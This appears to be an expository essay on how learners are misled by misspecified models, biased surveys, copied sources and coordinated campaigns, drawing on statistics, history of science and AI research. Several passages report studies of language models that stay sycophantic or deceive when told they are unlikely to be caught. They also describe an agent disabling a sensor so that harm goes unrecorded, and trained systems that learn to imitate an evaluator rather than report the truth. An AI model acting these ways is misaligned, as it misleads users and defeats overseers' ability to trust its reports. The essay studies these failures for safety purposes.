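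For a fixed ρ, the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample, grows with the square root of the population. The survey data fit this pattern: the conventional intervals tended to miss Trump's actual share by more in states with more voters. No one can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because it contains only people who were included and so has no direct information about how inclusion varies with the answer. Meng could calculate ρ only because Trump's actual share was known after the election.

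COVID-19 vaccination is another case where the answer is known. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose. Delphi–Facebook recruited through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 every two weeks. Axios–Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 people per round from a panel recruited by randomly sampling postal addresses, and gave internet access to members who had none.

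By May 2021, Delphi–Facebook was 17 percentage points too high and Household Pulse 14 points too high, while Axios–Ipsos, a much smaller survey, was off by 4.2 points. The 95% intervals from Axios–Ipsos contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph, yet its effective sample size in April was below 10. Its error arose partly because it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points and did not correct for education or race. But Household Pulse corrected for both and was still far too high, so reweighting by the obvious characteristics does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The larger survey was also less accurate in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* reports an average error of 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 responses and 14% for one with 2,700.

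The designers of the Facebook survey responded to an early version of the analysis in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They conceded the overestimate but disputed the conclusion, arguing that ρ is hard to interpret when people also misreport their own vaccinations, and that a single figure for the national average is little help in judging a survey built to track trends and compare places. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states had a correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking. A random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank them equally well in the summer. Bradley and colleagues also found that the rankings had improved a lot by May.

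Both sides can be right, because a bias that is the same everywhere cancels out of a comparison. But the bias has to stay constant, and Delphi–Facebook's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading. Similarly, a learner trained on a selective corpus may rank things correctly and still be badly wrong about how common any of them is.

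### When the best available theory loses

When every model in a large set is wrong, Bayesian learning needs extra conditions to be sure of finding the best one, although Berk's result seems to guarantee that it will. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which it is not enough for the prior to include models close to the best one.

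Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found the problem in regression, one of the most common tasks in statistics. To generate each point in their simplest dataset, they toss a fair coin. On heads, they draw x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to exactly zero. The right curve is therefore the flat line y = 0, and about half of the points lie exactly on it.

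The learner in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment considers polynomial curves, from a flat line up to degree 50 in the version they plot, and gives the flat line a substantial prior. Its one false assumption is that the noise is equally strong everywhere. Among its theories, the flat line with a middling noise level is closest to the truth in KL divergence and predicts y with the smallest squared error. But with 100 data points, the learner settled on a wavy curve that predicted badly. It did very well when they removed the points at zero, which ought to have been the easiest.

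In related experiments without a fixed limit on complexity, the posterior moved to more and more complicated theories as data accumulated. With a single large but finite model, the posterior eventually recovered, but only after far more data than a correct model would have needed.

This happens because a Bayesian predicts with an average over theories, and the average can be more confident in some places than others even though each wavy curve comes with noise of constant strength. Averaging curves that agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere produces a forecast that is confident near zero and vague elsewhere, which matches these data. The average therefore assigns the data a higher probability than the flat line does, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. The learner does better than its best theory by the logarithmic score, but worse at estimating the curve, which is what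 the user wanted.

This evidence comes from simulation. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved that Bayesian learning can fail in this way, but for a much more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen say that research is still needed to find out how often the failure occurs with real data. Their example still shows that a Bayesian learner with a wrong model is not guaranteed to find the best approximation to the truth.

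### A learner that acts on its mistakes

The learners discussed so far only observe data. A learner that also acts can make a wrong model self-confirming, because its actions determine which data it sees. Economists have developed a theory of such agents, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) notes that their behaviour sometimes never converges. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong.

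In one model, an agent chooses between agreeing with a user's mistake and correcting it honestly. Someone then approves or disapproves, and the agent's goal is to win approval. The true approval rates are p_S for sycophancy and p_H for honesty. The agent does not know these rates, and all its hypotheses wrongly assume that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ. None of them allows for people usually approving of both.

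If the agent agrees a fraction π of the time, the KL-closest theory is

θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

and the agent prefers to agree whenever θ* is above one half. Suppose honesty wins approval 90% of the time and agreement 60%. An agent that always agrees observes 60% approval, infers that honesty would get only 40%, and goes on agreeing. An agent that is always honest observes 90%, infers that agreement would get 10%, and stays honest. Where the agent ends up depends on where it starts.

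Xu and colleagues proved how the agent behaves for every pair of approval rates. If p_H is above one half and p_S is below it, only honesty can persist. If both are above one half, either behaviour can last, even if honesty is approved much more often. If both are below, the agent never settles on either behaviour. Whichever answer it gives is approved less often than it expected, which makes the other look better, so it can switch back and forth indefinitely. They compare this with another theorem, which shows that an agent with a correct model is honest whenever p_H is greater than p_S.

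That comparison is a little unfair, because the agent in the benchmark already knows both approval rates. An agent that estimated them separately, but never tried honesty, could also keep agreeing out of ignorance. The difference appears once the agent experiments. If the agent in the example gave an honest answer one time in ten, it would soon discover from separate estimates that honesty does better. With the flawed theories, it would still prefer to agree, because θ* is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. In this example, its preference changes only when more than 20% of its answers are honest.

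Another theorem concerns an agent that may be punished if it is caught deceiving. The agent can consider only a limited range of probabilities of getting caught. If deception looks worthwhile even at the highest probability in that range, the agent deceives forever. Each punishment raises its estimate toward the top of the range, but no evidence can raise it further.

The theorems describe idealised agents. To see whether language models behave similarly, Xu and colleagues ran experiments with six of them, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models responded to users' factual errors and received simulated approval or disapproval. Each model saw its ten most recent results in the prompt but was not retrained. The experiment covered a grid of 100 pairs of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each pair. The models were reliably honest at the approval rates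 for which the theorem guarantees honesty. When both rates were high, they often became stuck in sycophancy, and when both were low, they switched behaviour most often.

The results match the theorem well, but they do not show that the models hold the flawed theories. A model that simply repeated whatever was just approved, and switched after disapproval, would produce much the same pattern.

The deception experiment is weaker evidence. A successful deception earned 100 points, a failed one lost 100, and honesty always earned 10, so deception had the higher expected score only if the chance of getting caught was below 45%. Xu and colleagues used system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to make some models overconfident and others pessimistic. The overconfident models deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught,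 and the pessimistic ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. The theorem predicts this behavior for agents that cannot revise their beliefs beyond a fixed range, but we would also expect it from models that can revise their beliefs but follow their instructions.

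## Sources that share an error

Ten newspapers that reprint one dispatch are an extreme case, since they all repeat its errors. More often, sources share only some of their errors because they rely on some of the same books or instruments.

### The effective number of reports

Suppose any two of n reports have errors with a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always the same. Averaging n independent reports divides the variance of the error by n. Correlation makes the variance of the average larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each report shares part of its error with the n − 1 others. The average is therefore only as accurate as an average of

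n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reports. This is the effective number of reports. If ρ is 0.3, ten reports are worth 2.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 3.26 and a thousand are worth 3.33. No quantity of reports is worth more than 1/ρ.

The classic argument for trusting large numbers of people is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability, above one half, then the majority of a larger group is right more often, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, for example, the majority of eleven voters is right 98.8% of the time. Versions for dependent voters, including one that Ladha proved in 1992 (reviewed in *More, better or different?*, 2024), need extra conditions. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives one such condition, that the average correlation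 must not grow too much, since highly correlated voters all vote the same way and adding more achieves little.

The average correlation does not by itself determine how accurate a large majority can be. A standard model of dependence adds an opinion leader whom voters may follow, and Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this model into correlations. Suppose the leader is right with probability 0.8, and each voter copies the leader with probability q and otherwise judges independently, also with a reliability of 0.8. The correlation between two voters is then q². When the leader is wrong, a voter is still right with probability 0.8(1 − q), which is above one half only if q is below 37.5%. Below that threshold, a large majority is almost always right. Above it, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, one time in five, no matter how many people vote. The correlation at the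 threshold is only 0.14. (If everybody copied the leader on 14% of questions and nobody did on the rest, the correlation would be the same, but a large majority would be right 97% of the time.)

### A one percent chance of a shared origin

In the running example, ten unanimous reports for X multiply its odds by about a million if they are independent and by 4 if they all copy one origin. Usually the learner doesn't know which is the case. Suppose it gives a probability of 1% to the possibility that every report copies a single origin with a reliability of 0.8, and 99% to independence. Then n unanimous reports multiply the odds of X by

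(0.99 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.99 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.2)

For ten reports this is 0.1143 ÷ 0.0020, or about 57.

| Unanimous reports | Multiplier if certainly independent | Multiplier with a 1% chance of copying | Probability of copying, starting from even odds on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1% |
| 3 | 64 | 52 | 2% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 143 | 3% |
| 10 | about a million | 57 | 9% |
| 20 | about a trillion | 10 | 47% |
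| 30 | about 10¹⁸ | 4.6 | 89% |

The multiplier peaks at five reports and then falls towards 4. If X is false, ten independent sources will all assert it about once in ten million cases, whereas a copied mistake has a probability of 0.2%. After the first few reports, almost all of the remaining chance that X is false comes from copying, and further agreement can't reduce it. Even if X is true, independent sources are less likely to be unanimous as their number grows. Ten sources that are each right 80% of the time should all agree on the truth only 11% of the time.

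The original split of seven to three, which multiplies the odds by 256, is therefore stronger evidence for X than ten unanimous reports, because a single dissent proves that the reports do not all copy the same origin. A split of nine to one is stronger still and multiplies the odds by 65,536. These results assume that copying is exact and complete. A learner that also allowed for partial copying, or for a deliberate campaign that plants a few dissenters, would treat a dissent as weaker evidence of independence.

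The correlation between any two reports in this example is 0.01, so the formula for the effective number gives 9.2 independent reports for the ten, but their agreement is worth only about 2.9. The formula describes the error of an average across all possible sets of reports, whereas a rare shared origin matters most when the reports are unanimous. A low average correlation is therefore no reason to trust unanimous reports. Even if the chance of copying is only one in a million, the multiplier peaks at about 390,000, after eleven reports.

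### When agreement is too good to be true

The same rise and fall occurs whenever a rare hidden failure would make all the observations agree. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) starts with a Roman pot found in Britain that is equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots, half of them British, were contaminated by makers who added the element to their clay, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. As positive results come in, the probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five tests, then falls towards 50%. It falls further than in the running example because test results from a contaminated pot give no information about its origin, whereas a copied report is still right 80% of the time.

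Gunn and colleagues' second case is a police identity parade. They took their figures from an experiment in which witnesses picked out a guilty person 52% of the time and would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Suppose that 1% of parades are so badly run that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses. With thirteen, it falls to 52%. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten who agree are still weaker evidence than three.

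Gunn and colleagues also use the effect to explain a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital cases, had to acquit a defendant whom it unanimously found guilty. In their model, the probability of guilt falls as the vote approaches unanimity. However, they borrow the error rates from modern juries and treat the judges as independent. The Talmud also gives a different reason for the rule, which is the need to wait a day for new points in the defendant's favour.

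Cryptographic software often needs prime numbers, and each round of the Rabin–Miller test has at most a one in four chance of accepting a composite number. Sixty-four rounds should therefore reduce the risk to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error that changes one bit of the program could make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times larger. After about 21 rounds, repeating the test barely reduces the risk further, while error-correcting memory removes most of it.

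The exact peaks depend on failure rates that Gunn and colleagues mostly assumed, and on failures being all-or-nothing. They acknowledge that real biases vary in degree. If the failed test still carries a little information about the answer, confidence falls at first and then climbs back towards certainty as the learner uses that information.

### Errors that spread through the scientific record

Between 1935 and 1941, physicists published several values for the speed of light that agreed closely but were about 17 km/s too low. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) recounts that the first, 299,774 km/s, came from almost 3,000 observations with a rotating mirror in California. Two other physicists then used electrically modulated light and got results between 299,771 and 299,776 km/s. After reviewing these measurements, Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s. By 1950, the best measurement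 was 299,792.7 ± 0.25 km/s.

Birge later noticed that eight of the old results, from six investigators and four methods, agreed about twice as well as expected from their stated errors. He explained that an experimenter whose result is far from the accepted value looks for faults in the apparatus and corrects them until the result comes close, and "then he stops!" Although each measurement was a real experiment, its final value depended partly on the earlier results.

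Radar exposed the error during the Second World War, when British engineers who guided bombers by radio found that the official speed of light gave the wrong distances. In 1949, Carl Aslakson compared radar distances in the United States with ground surveys and obtained 299,792.4 kilometers per second. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently arrived at almost the same figure. The surveys served as an anchor, an observation whose reliability does not depend on the sources being judged. More measurements of the old kind would only have reduced the stated uncertainty around the wrong value, as long as experimenters kept stopping when they reached it. Some physicists now use blind analysis to prevent this. In a recent measurement of the muon's magnetism at Fermilab, an outsider changed the rate of the experiment's clock by a secret amount, and the researchers learned the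 amount only after they had decided to publish.

Measurements of other physical quantities had the same problem as those of the speed of light. Henrion and Fischhoff examined published values of physical constants in 1986, and the blog Overcoming Bias gives their main figures. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside their 98% intervals, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of measurements, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

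Biologists believed for about thirty years that human cells have 48 chromosomes. The number came from Theophilus Painter, who counted them in slices of testis in the 1920s. *Painter karyotype* (Carr, 2020) attributes the miscount to a narrowing in one pair, which made it look like two pairs joined end to end. *The Chromosome Number of Man* (Tjio and Levan, 1956) used a technique that spread the chromosomes apart, and reported 46 in all but 4 of 265 cells.

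Tjio and Levan mention three colleagues who had earlier counted 46 chromosomes repeatedly in liver cells but suspended their study because they couldn't find the other two they expected. Tjio and Levan also thought that many published photographs fitted 46 better than 48. Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes* describes groups that felt sure of 46 but deferred to Painter's count of 48. If researchers publish a count only when it comes to 48, every published count will be 48 whichever number is right, so its likelihood ratio is 1. More published counts selected this way would therefore have provided no evidence about which number was right. More photographs might have exposed the mistake, as might a recount of the existing ones by someone who didn't know Painter's result.

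In both cases the later sources at least made observations of their own, but many scientific papers simply cite a claim. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces the spread of one such claim, that β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, with 675 citations among them. The four most influential papers with supporting data came from a single laboratory, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres and the others had five or fewer. But the supporting papers received 94% of the citations to original data.

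The claim spread mostly through reviews. A citation path is a chain of citations from one paper to the next, and 95% of all such paths ran through four reviews by one research group. Some papers also turned hypotheses into facts. One stated that the protein deposits come before other damage to the fibres and cited a paper that had said only that they "may represent early changes." Greenberg tested whether the authority of the claim about β amyloid was justified, not whether the claim was true. More papers of the kind that filled the network could not have settled whether it was true. New data could have, but contrary data had existed for years without being refuted or cited.

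Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, investigated the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures contain original data, and 60–80% of citation paths lead to a source that contains no original data or doesn't give the number at all. The earliest original source they found for the 40% was a forecast about grain, not crops in general. From the available data, they calculated ranges of 18–50% for crops (using wheat and maize) and 45–90% for water. Both figures fall inside these ranges, so they may be right, but repeating them 3,000 times has made them seem more precise than the few original sources justify.

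### Errors that language models share

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

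Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would cause models that all answered correctly to be marked wrong. Attractive wrong answers are another cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, among the 15 models tested, those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

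Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar models equivalent to about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent. The fact that some items are hard for all the models explained little of the shortfall. People also disagree on many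 of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable, but that does not make the nine votes any more independent.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope, because the rate of shared mistakes also depends on how often each model is wrong. If two models accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the fraction that both accept is

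p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain. They studied 15 open models, mainly with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

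Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But the method misses the error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be.

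When models write part of a corpus, these correlations enter the evidence from which people and later models learn. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's responses do. The evidence can also become circular. Isaac illustrates this with an old story about Zanzibar, in which a retired captain fires a gun at noon by the watchmaker's clock, and the watchmaker sets the clock by the captain's gun. Models that learn from other models' text can preserve a mistake in the same way if the corpus contains no independent evidence to check it against.

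A rough calculation shows how much independence a corpus might lose. Suppose models write a fraction m of the documents on some question, with Kohli's correlation of 0.39 between their errors, while human authors err independently and everyone is equally reliable. The average correlation in a large corpus is then about 0.39m², so the effective number of documents cannot exceed about 1 ÷ (0.39m²). If models write a tenth of the documents, the limit is about 256. If they write half, it is about 10, even if the corpus contains a million documents. Kohli's figure comes from test questions, and errors in documents by a single model may well be more strongly correlated. The limit also assumes that the learner gives every document equal weight. A learner that could recognise the models' text, or use an algorithm that detects copying, could give that text less weight and still use the human-written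 documents in full. This becomes harder when the human authors have asked a model for the answer.

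## When false and true accounts predict the same corpus

A learner that allows for copying, bias and dishonesty may still be unable to tell whether X is true, because a false account of the corpus can fit it exactly as well as the true one. Suppose that honest sources are right with probability 0.8, but X is false and every source that mentions it belongs to a campaign to promote it. To avoid suspicious unanimity, the organisers have each source assert X with probability 0.8 and deny it otherwise. The theories "X is true and the sources are honest" and "X is false and the sources promote X" then give every sequence of reports the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many reports the learner sees.

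Statisticians call theories that predict the same data observationally equivalent. A learner can face such theories even when the true one is among those it considers. The reports eliminate a third theory, that X is false and the sources are honest. But the other two imply the same distribution of reports, so Doob's theorem does not apply and the odds between them stay at their prior value.

Suppose the learner gives a campaign of this kind a probability of 1% if X is false and zero if X is true. If it starts at even odds on X, a long run of reports that split 80 to 20 raises the odds of X to 100 to 1 but no higher. If it starts with a prior of one in a thousand, the odds stop at about 1 to 10, so the learner still rates X as probably false.

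### Campaigns without dissent

A cruder campaign has every source assert X. Suppose the learner gives such a campaign a probability of 1% whether or not X is true, and otherwise treats the sources as independent and 80% reliable. Then n unanimous reports multiply the odds of X by

(0.99 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.01)

For ten reports the multiplier is about 12, compared with 57 for a 1% chance of copying. Copied reports still reflect one honest judgment, but a campaign's reports reflect none, so the multiplier tends to 1 as reports accumulate.

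People also campaign for true claims, as when a company advertises a drug that works. If the learner instead assigns a campaign for X zero probability when X is true and 1% when X is false, the multiplier becomes 0.8ⁿ ÷ (0.99 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.01).

| Unanimous reports | Multiplier if campaigns are equally likely either way | Multiplier if campaigns occur only when X is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
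| 4 | 36 | 35 |
| 10 | 12 | 11 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 1.001 | 0.001 |

In the last column, 25 unanimous reports for X are evidence against X. Honest sources would all support a true claim only 0.4% of the time, while a false claim has a 1% chance of having a campaign behind it.

This reversal requires that honest sources sometimes make mistakes on every question. Nobody suspects a campaign when thousands of documents agree that Paris is the capital of France. If one question in ten is so easy that honest sources never get it wrong, the multiplier in the last column falls towards 10 instead of towards zero. In general, the multiplier tends to the probability that honest sources agree completely about a truth, divided by the probability of a campaign for a falsehood. A learner cannot estimate either probability from the reports about X.

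### Miracles and telepathy

Hume applied much the same reasoning to miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). When someone claims to have seen a dead man restored to life, Hume compares the probability that the witness is lying or mistaken with the probability that the event happened. He rejects "the greater miracle", so he believes the witness only if false testimony would be more miraculous than the event.

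An event with a prior of one in a million needs a likelihood ratio of more than a million before it is more probable than not. Ten independent witnesses who are each right 80% of the time provide a ratio of just over a million. But if there is one chance in 10,000 that all the witnesses are lying or deluded together, no number of them can raise the probability of the event above about 1%. This is a good reason for Hume to have also wanted witnesses whose education, good sense and integrity ruled out delusion and deceit. He claimed that no miracle in history had enough of them.

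The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked out a modern case in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his probability textbook, under the heading *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. In a published experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed cards with a one in five chance of being right each time, and reportedly scored 9,410 hits in 37,100 trials. Chance alone would give about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. The data favor the theory that telepathy raised her success rate to 25.4% over the theory of pure chance by only 0.0085 nats per guess, but over the whole experiment that adds up to about 314 nats, or odds of roughly 10¹³⁶ to 1.

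Jaynes put his prior for extrasensory perception at about one in ten billion, which is far too high to outweigh such odds. Yet he did not believe in it, and he thought this was rational because he knew only that somebody had reported the data. Mistakes in the records, a hidden mirror, the omission of Mrs Stewart's bad days, or fabrication could each have produced the same report. Jaynes grouped these together as "deception" and judged each more probable beforehand than telepathy.

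If deception has a prior probability of one in a million, it starts out 10,000 times as probable as telepathy. The data rule out pure chance, which had almost all of the prior probability, and leave that ratio unchanged, so deception ends up with a probability of 99.99%. Jaynes called this the resurrection of dead hypotheses, in which an explanation that seemed too improbable to mention becomes probable once the data rule out the leading one. A higher score would have made chance even less probable without changing the ratio of deception to telepathy.

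The report in this example raises the probability of telepathy a million times, from one in ten billion to one in 10,000, although telepathy remains less probable than deception, which gains by the same factor. Jaynes therefore went too far, for this example, when he wrote that such a report has the opposite effect to the one its author wants. He noted that Laplace had said the same of people who tell of miracles. A report makes a claim *less* probable only if the report is more likely when the claim is false, as with 25 unanimous reports when campaigns promote only falsehoods. A high prior for deception does not guarantee this. A reader commenting on *Converging and diverging views* (2009), a blog post that reprints part of Jaynes's chapter, made a similar objection, arguing that even a deceitful opponent is a little more likely to assert something if it is true, because being caught in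 a lie would harm the opponent.

### How the same reports drive people apart

In the passage that the blog post reprints, Jaynes says that no theorem guarantees that people with different initial beliefs will come to agree as they see more of the same evidence. His reason is that what people receive is usually someone's claim, and they may have different opinions of whoever made it.

For example, suppose two readers start at even odds on X and get all their reports from the same newspaper. Both think the newspaper is either honest, and right 80% of the time, or deceitful, and wrong 80% of the time. The first reader gives honesty a probability of 90%, and the second gives it 10%. After one report for X, the first reader gives X a probability of 74%, and the second gives it 26%. If about 80% of the many reports that follow are also for X, only two accounts remain plausible: X is true and the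 newspaper is honest, or X is false and the newspaper is deceitful. Both accounts predict the same reports, so each reader's probability for X approaches the probability they first gave to the newspaper being honest, which is 90% for the first reader and 10% for the second.

Jaynes thought this might explain why public controversies such as the Dreyfus affair, which divided France for twenty years, split people into extreme camps. It might also explain psychological experiments in which new information strengthened people's prejudices, which other researchers had taken as a sign of irrationality. The calculation shows that rational people can diverge in this way, but people who diverge may still be irrational, since they may have had no good reason for their distrust.

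Jaynes said that scientists reach agreement more easily because they rightly trust their colleagues. He claimed that a wrong experiment appears "only about once in a decade". The statistician Andrew Gelman quoted this passage in *ed jaynes outta control* (2017) and called it "amazing". The record of published physical constants suggests that Jaynes was much too optimistic. Shared trust produces agreement whether or not the sources deserve it, as it did among the biologists who accepted Painter's count of chromosomes.

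### When the records of harm fail

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that vetoes an AI agent's action if any plausible theory rates it as too dangerous. The guardrail has to learn about danger from records of past harm, and Bengio and colleagues describe two theories it might use, one that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when the records will show harm. While the recording process works, both theories predict the same records, so even a long history of perfect records can't show which theory is right.

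Failures in the records make the problem worse, because the learner sees only the record, which the theory about records predicts better. Suppose an agent disables a sensor and then does something that causes harm 90% of the time, and the log shows no harm. The theory about records gave that entry a probability of nearly 100%, while the theory about harm gave it 10%. Each such entry multiplies the odds of the wrong theory by ten. If the two theories started out equally probable and α, the guardrail's threshold for keeping a theory, is 0.01, two such entries remove the right theory from the committee.

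The guardrail therefore has to act before the first failure. Bengio and colleagues show that both theories remain on the committee until then, with a probability that approaches 1 as α shrinks. If tampering with the records is itself a harm under the theory about harm, the guardrail can veto the first attempt. This helps only with failures that the theory predicts and that the agent would cause, because when a sensor breaks by itself there is no action to veto.

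Training on human feedback can produce the same tie. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, studied the problem of getting an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot check. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns from the labels. It could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. As long as the engineer is right, both policies score equally well. They differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where an honest answer would be most useful.

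Friedl and colleagues proved two theorems about this situation. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every optimal system imitates the evaluator. As with the records of harm, an accurate system and an imitator fit perfect labels equally well, but the imitator fits faulty labels better. The first theorem does not give the probability of a bad outcome, and it does not rule out methods that look at more than behaviour, such as those that examine a system's internal workings.

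### What breaks the tie

An anchor can separate an honest account from a deceptive one. Suppose the two newspaper readers obtain an independent measurement that is right 99% of the time, and it indicates that X is false. This divides the odds of X by 99, so the first reader falls from 90% to 8% and the second from 10% to 0.1%. A second measurement with the same result brings the first reader down to 0.1% as well. Both have learned that the newspaper is deceitful, so they can use its reports on other subjects by believing the opposite.

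Jaynes gives a historical example in his discussion of Mrs Stewart. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as folklore. More stories from the same kinds of witness would have made little difference, because such stories would be expected even if they were folklore. The fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine, and this changed educated opinion, including Laplace's. Jaynes had a similar experience. He and G. L. Bretthorst found a way to analyse signals at a resolution orders of magnitude better than existing methods achieved, and at first nobody believed them. They overcame this by giving away their programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

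A learner that has only text cannot examine a meteorite. It can read an article about the fragments, but a campaign can forge that article like any other report. Its anchors are mostly things it can check itself, such as a proof or the output of a program it runs. To check anything else, it needs someone to connect it to instruments, and it must then consider whether anyone has tampered with them.

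A false account also has consequences that its author did not plan. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which explains why things fall by claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². For a ball dropped in a closed room, this predicts the same motion as gravity. But a rigid flat Earth would have the same acceleration everywhere, whereas instruments measure about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 at the poles. A believer can explain the difference by adding another force, but that force would have further consequences of its own.

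Consequences of this kind can together settle a question even when each is weak evidence. A campaign might try to convince people that a bridge opened in 1932 when it opened in 1934. The organisers can plant articles about the opening, but they may overlook the ferry timetables, traffic counts and postcards from 1933. Twenty such records, independent of one another and each only twice as probable under the true date as under the false one, would together favour the true date by about a million to one.

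A careful campaign would forge those records as well, but each forgery is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each planted document has a 1% chance of containing a contradiction that an honest document would not. The chance that 500 of them contain none is 0.7%, so finding none multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by about 150. If the forgers slip only once in 10,000 documents, the factor is 1.05. Consistency is therefore strong evidence against careless forgers but very weak evidence against careful ones. Forgers can also easily stay consistent about a claim with few consequences, such as what a dead politician privately intended, and in such cases the evidence may never favour either account.

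### Does simplicity favour the truth?

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, the learner could prefer the simpler one. Bengio suggests a prior that does this by giving a theory that takes L bits to describe a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect simplicity to lead their proposed system to the facts behind what people write. A single fact, such as that a compound has a certain property, can explain what many authors say in many contexts. A theory that omits the fact needs a separate explanation for each statement. If the system attached a hidden false meaning to a sentence, that meaning would take extra bits to describe and would probably not fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and other data related to the sentence.

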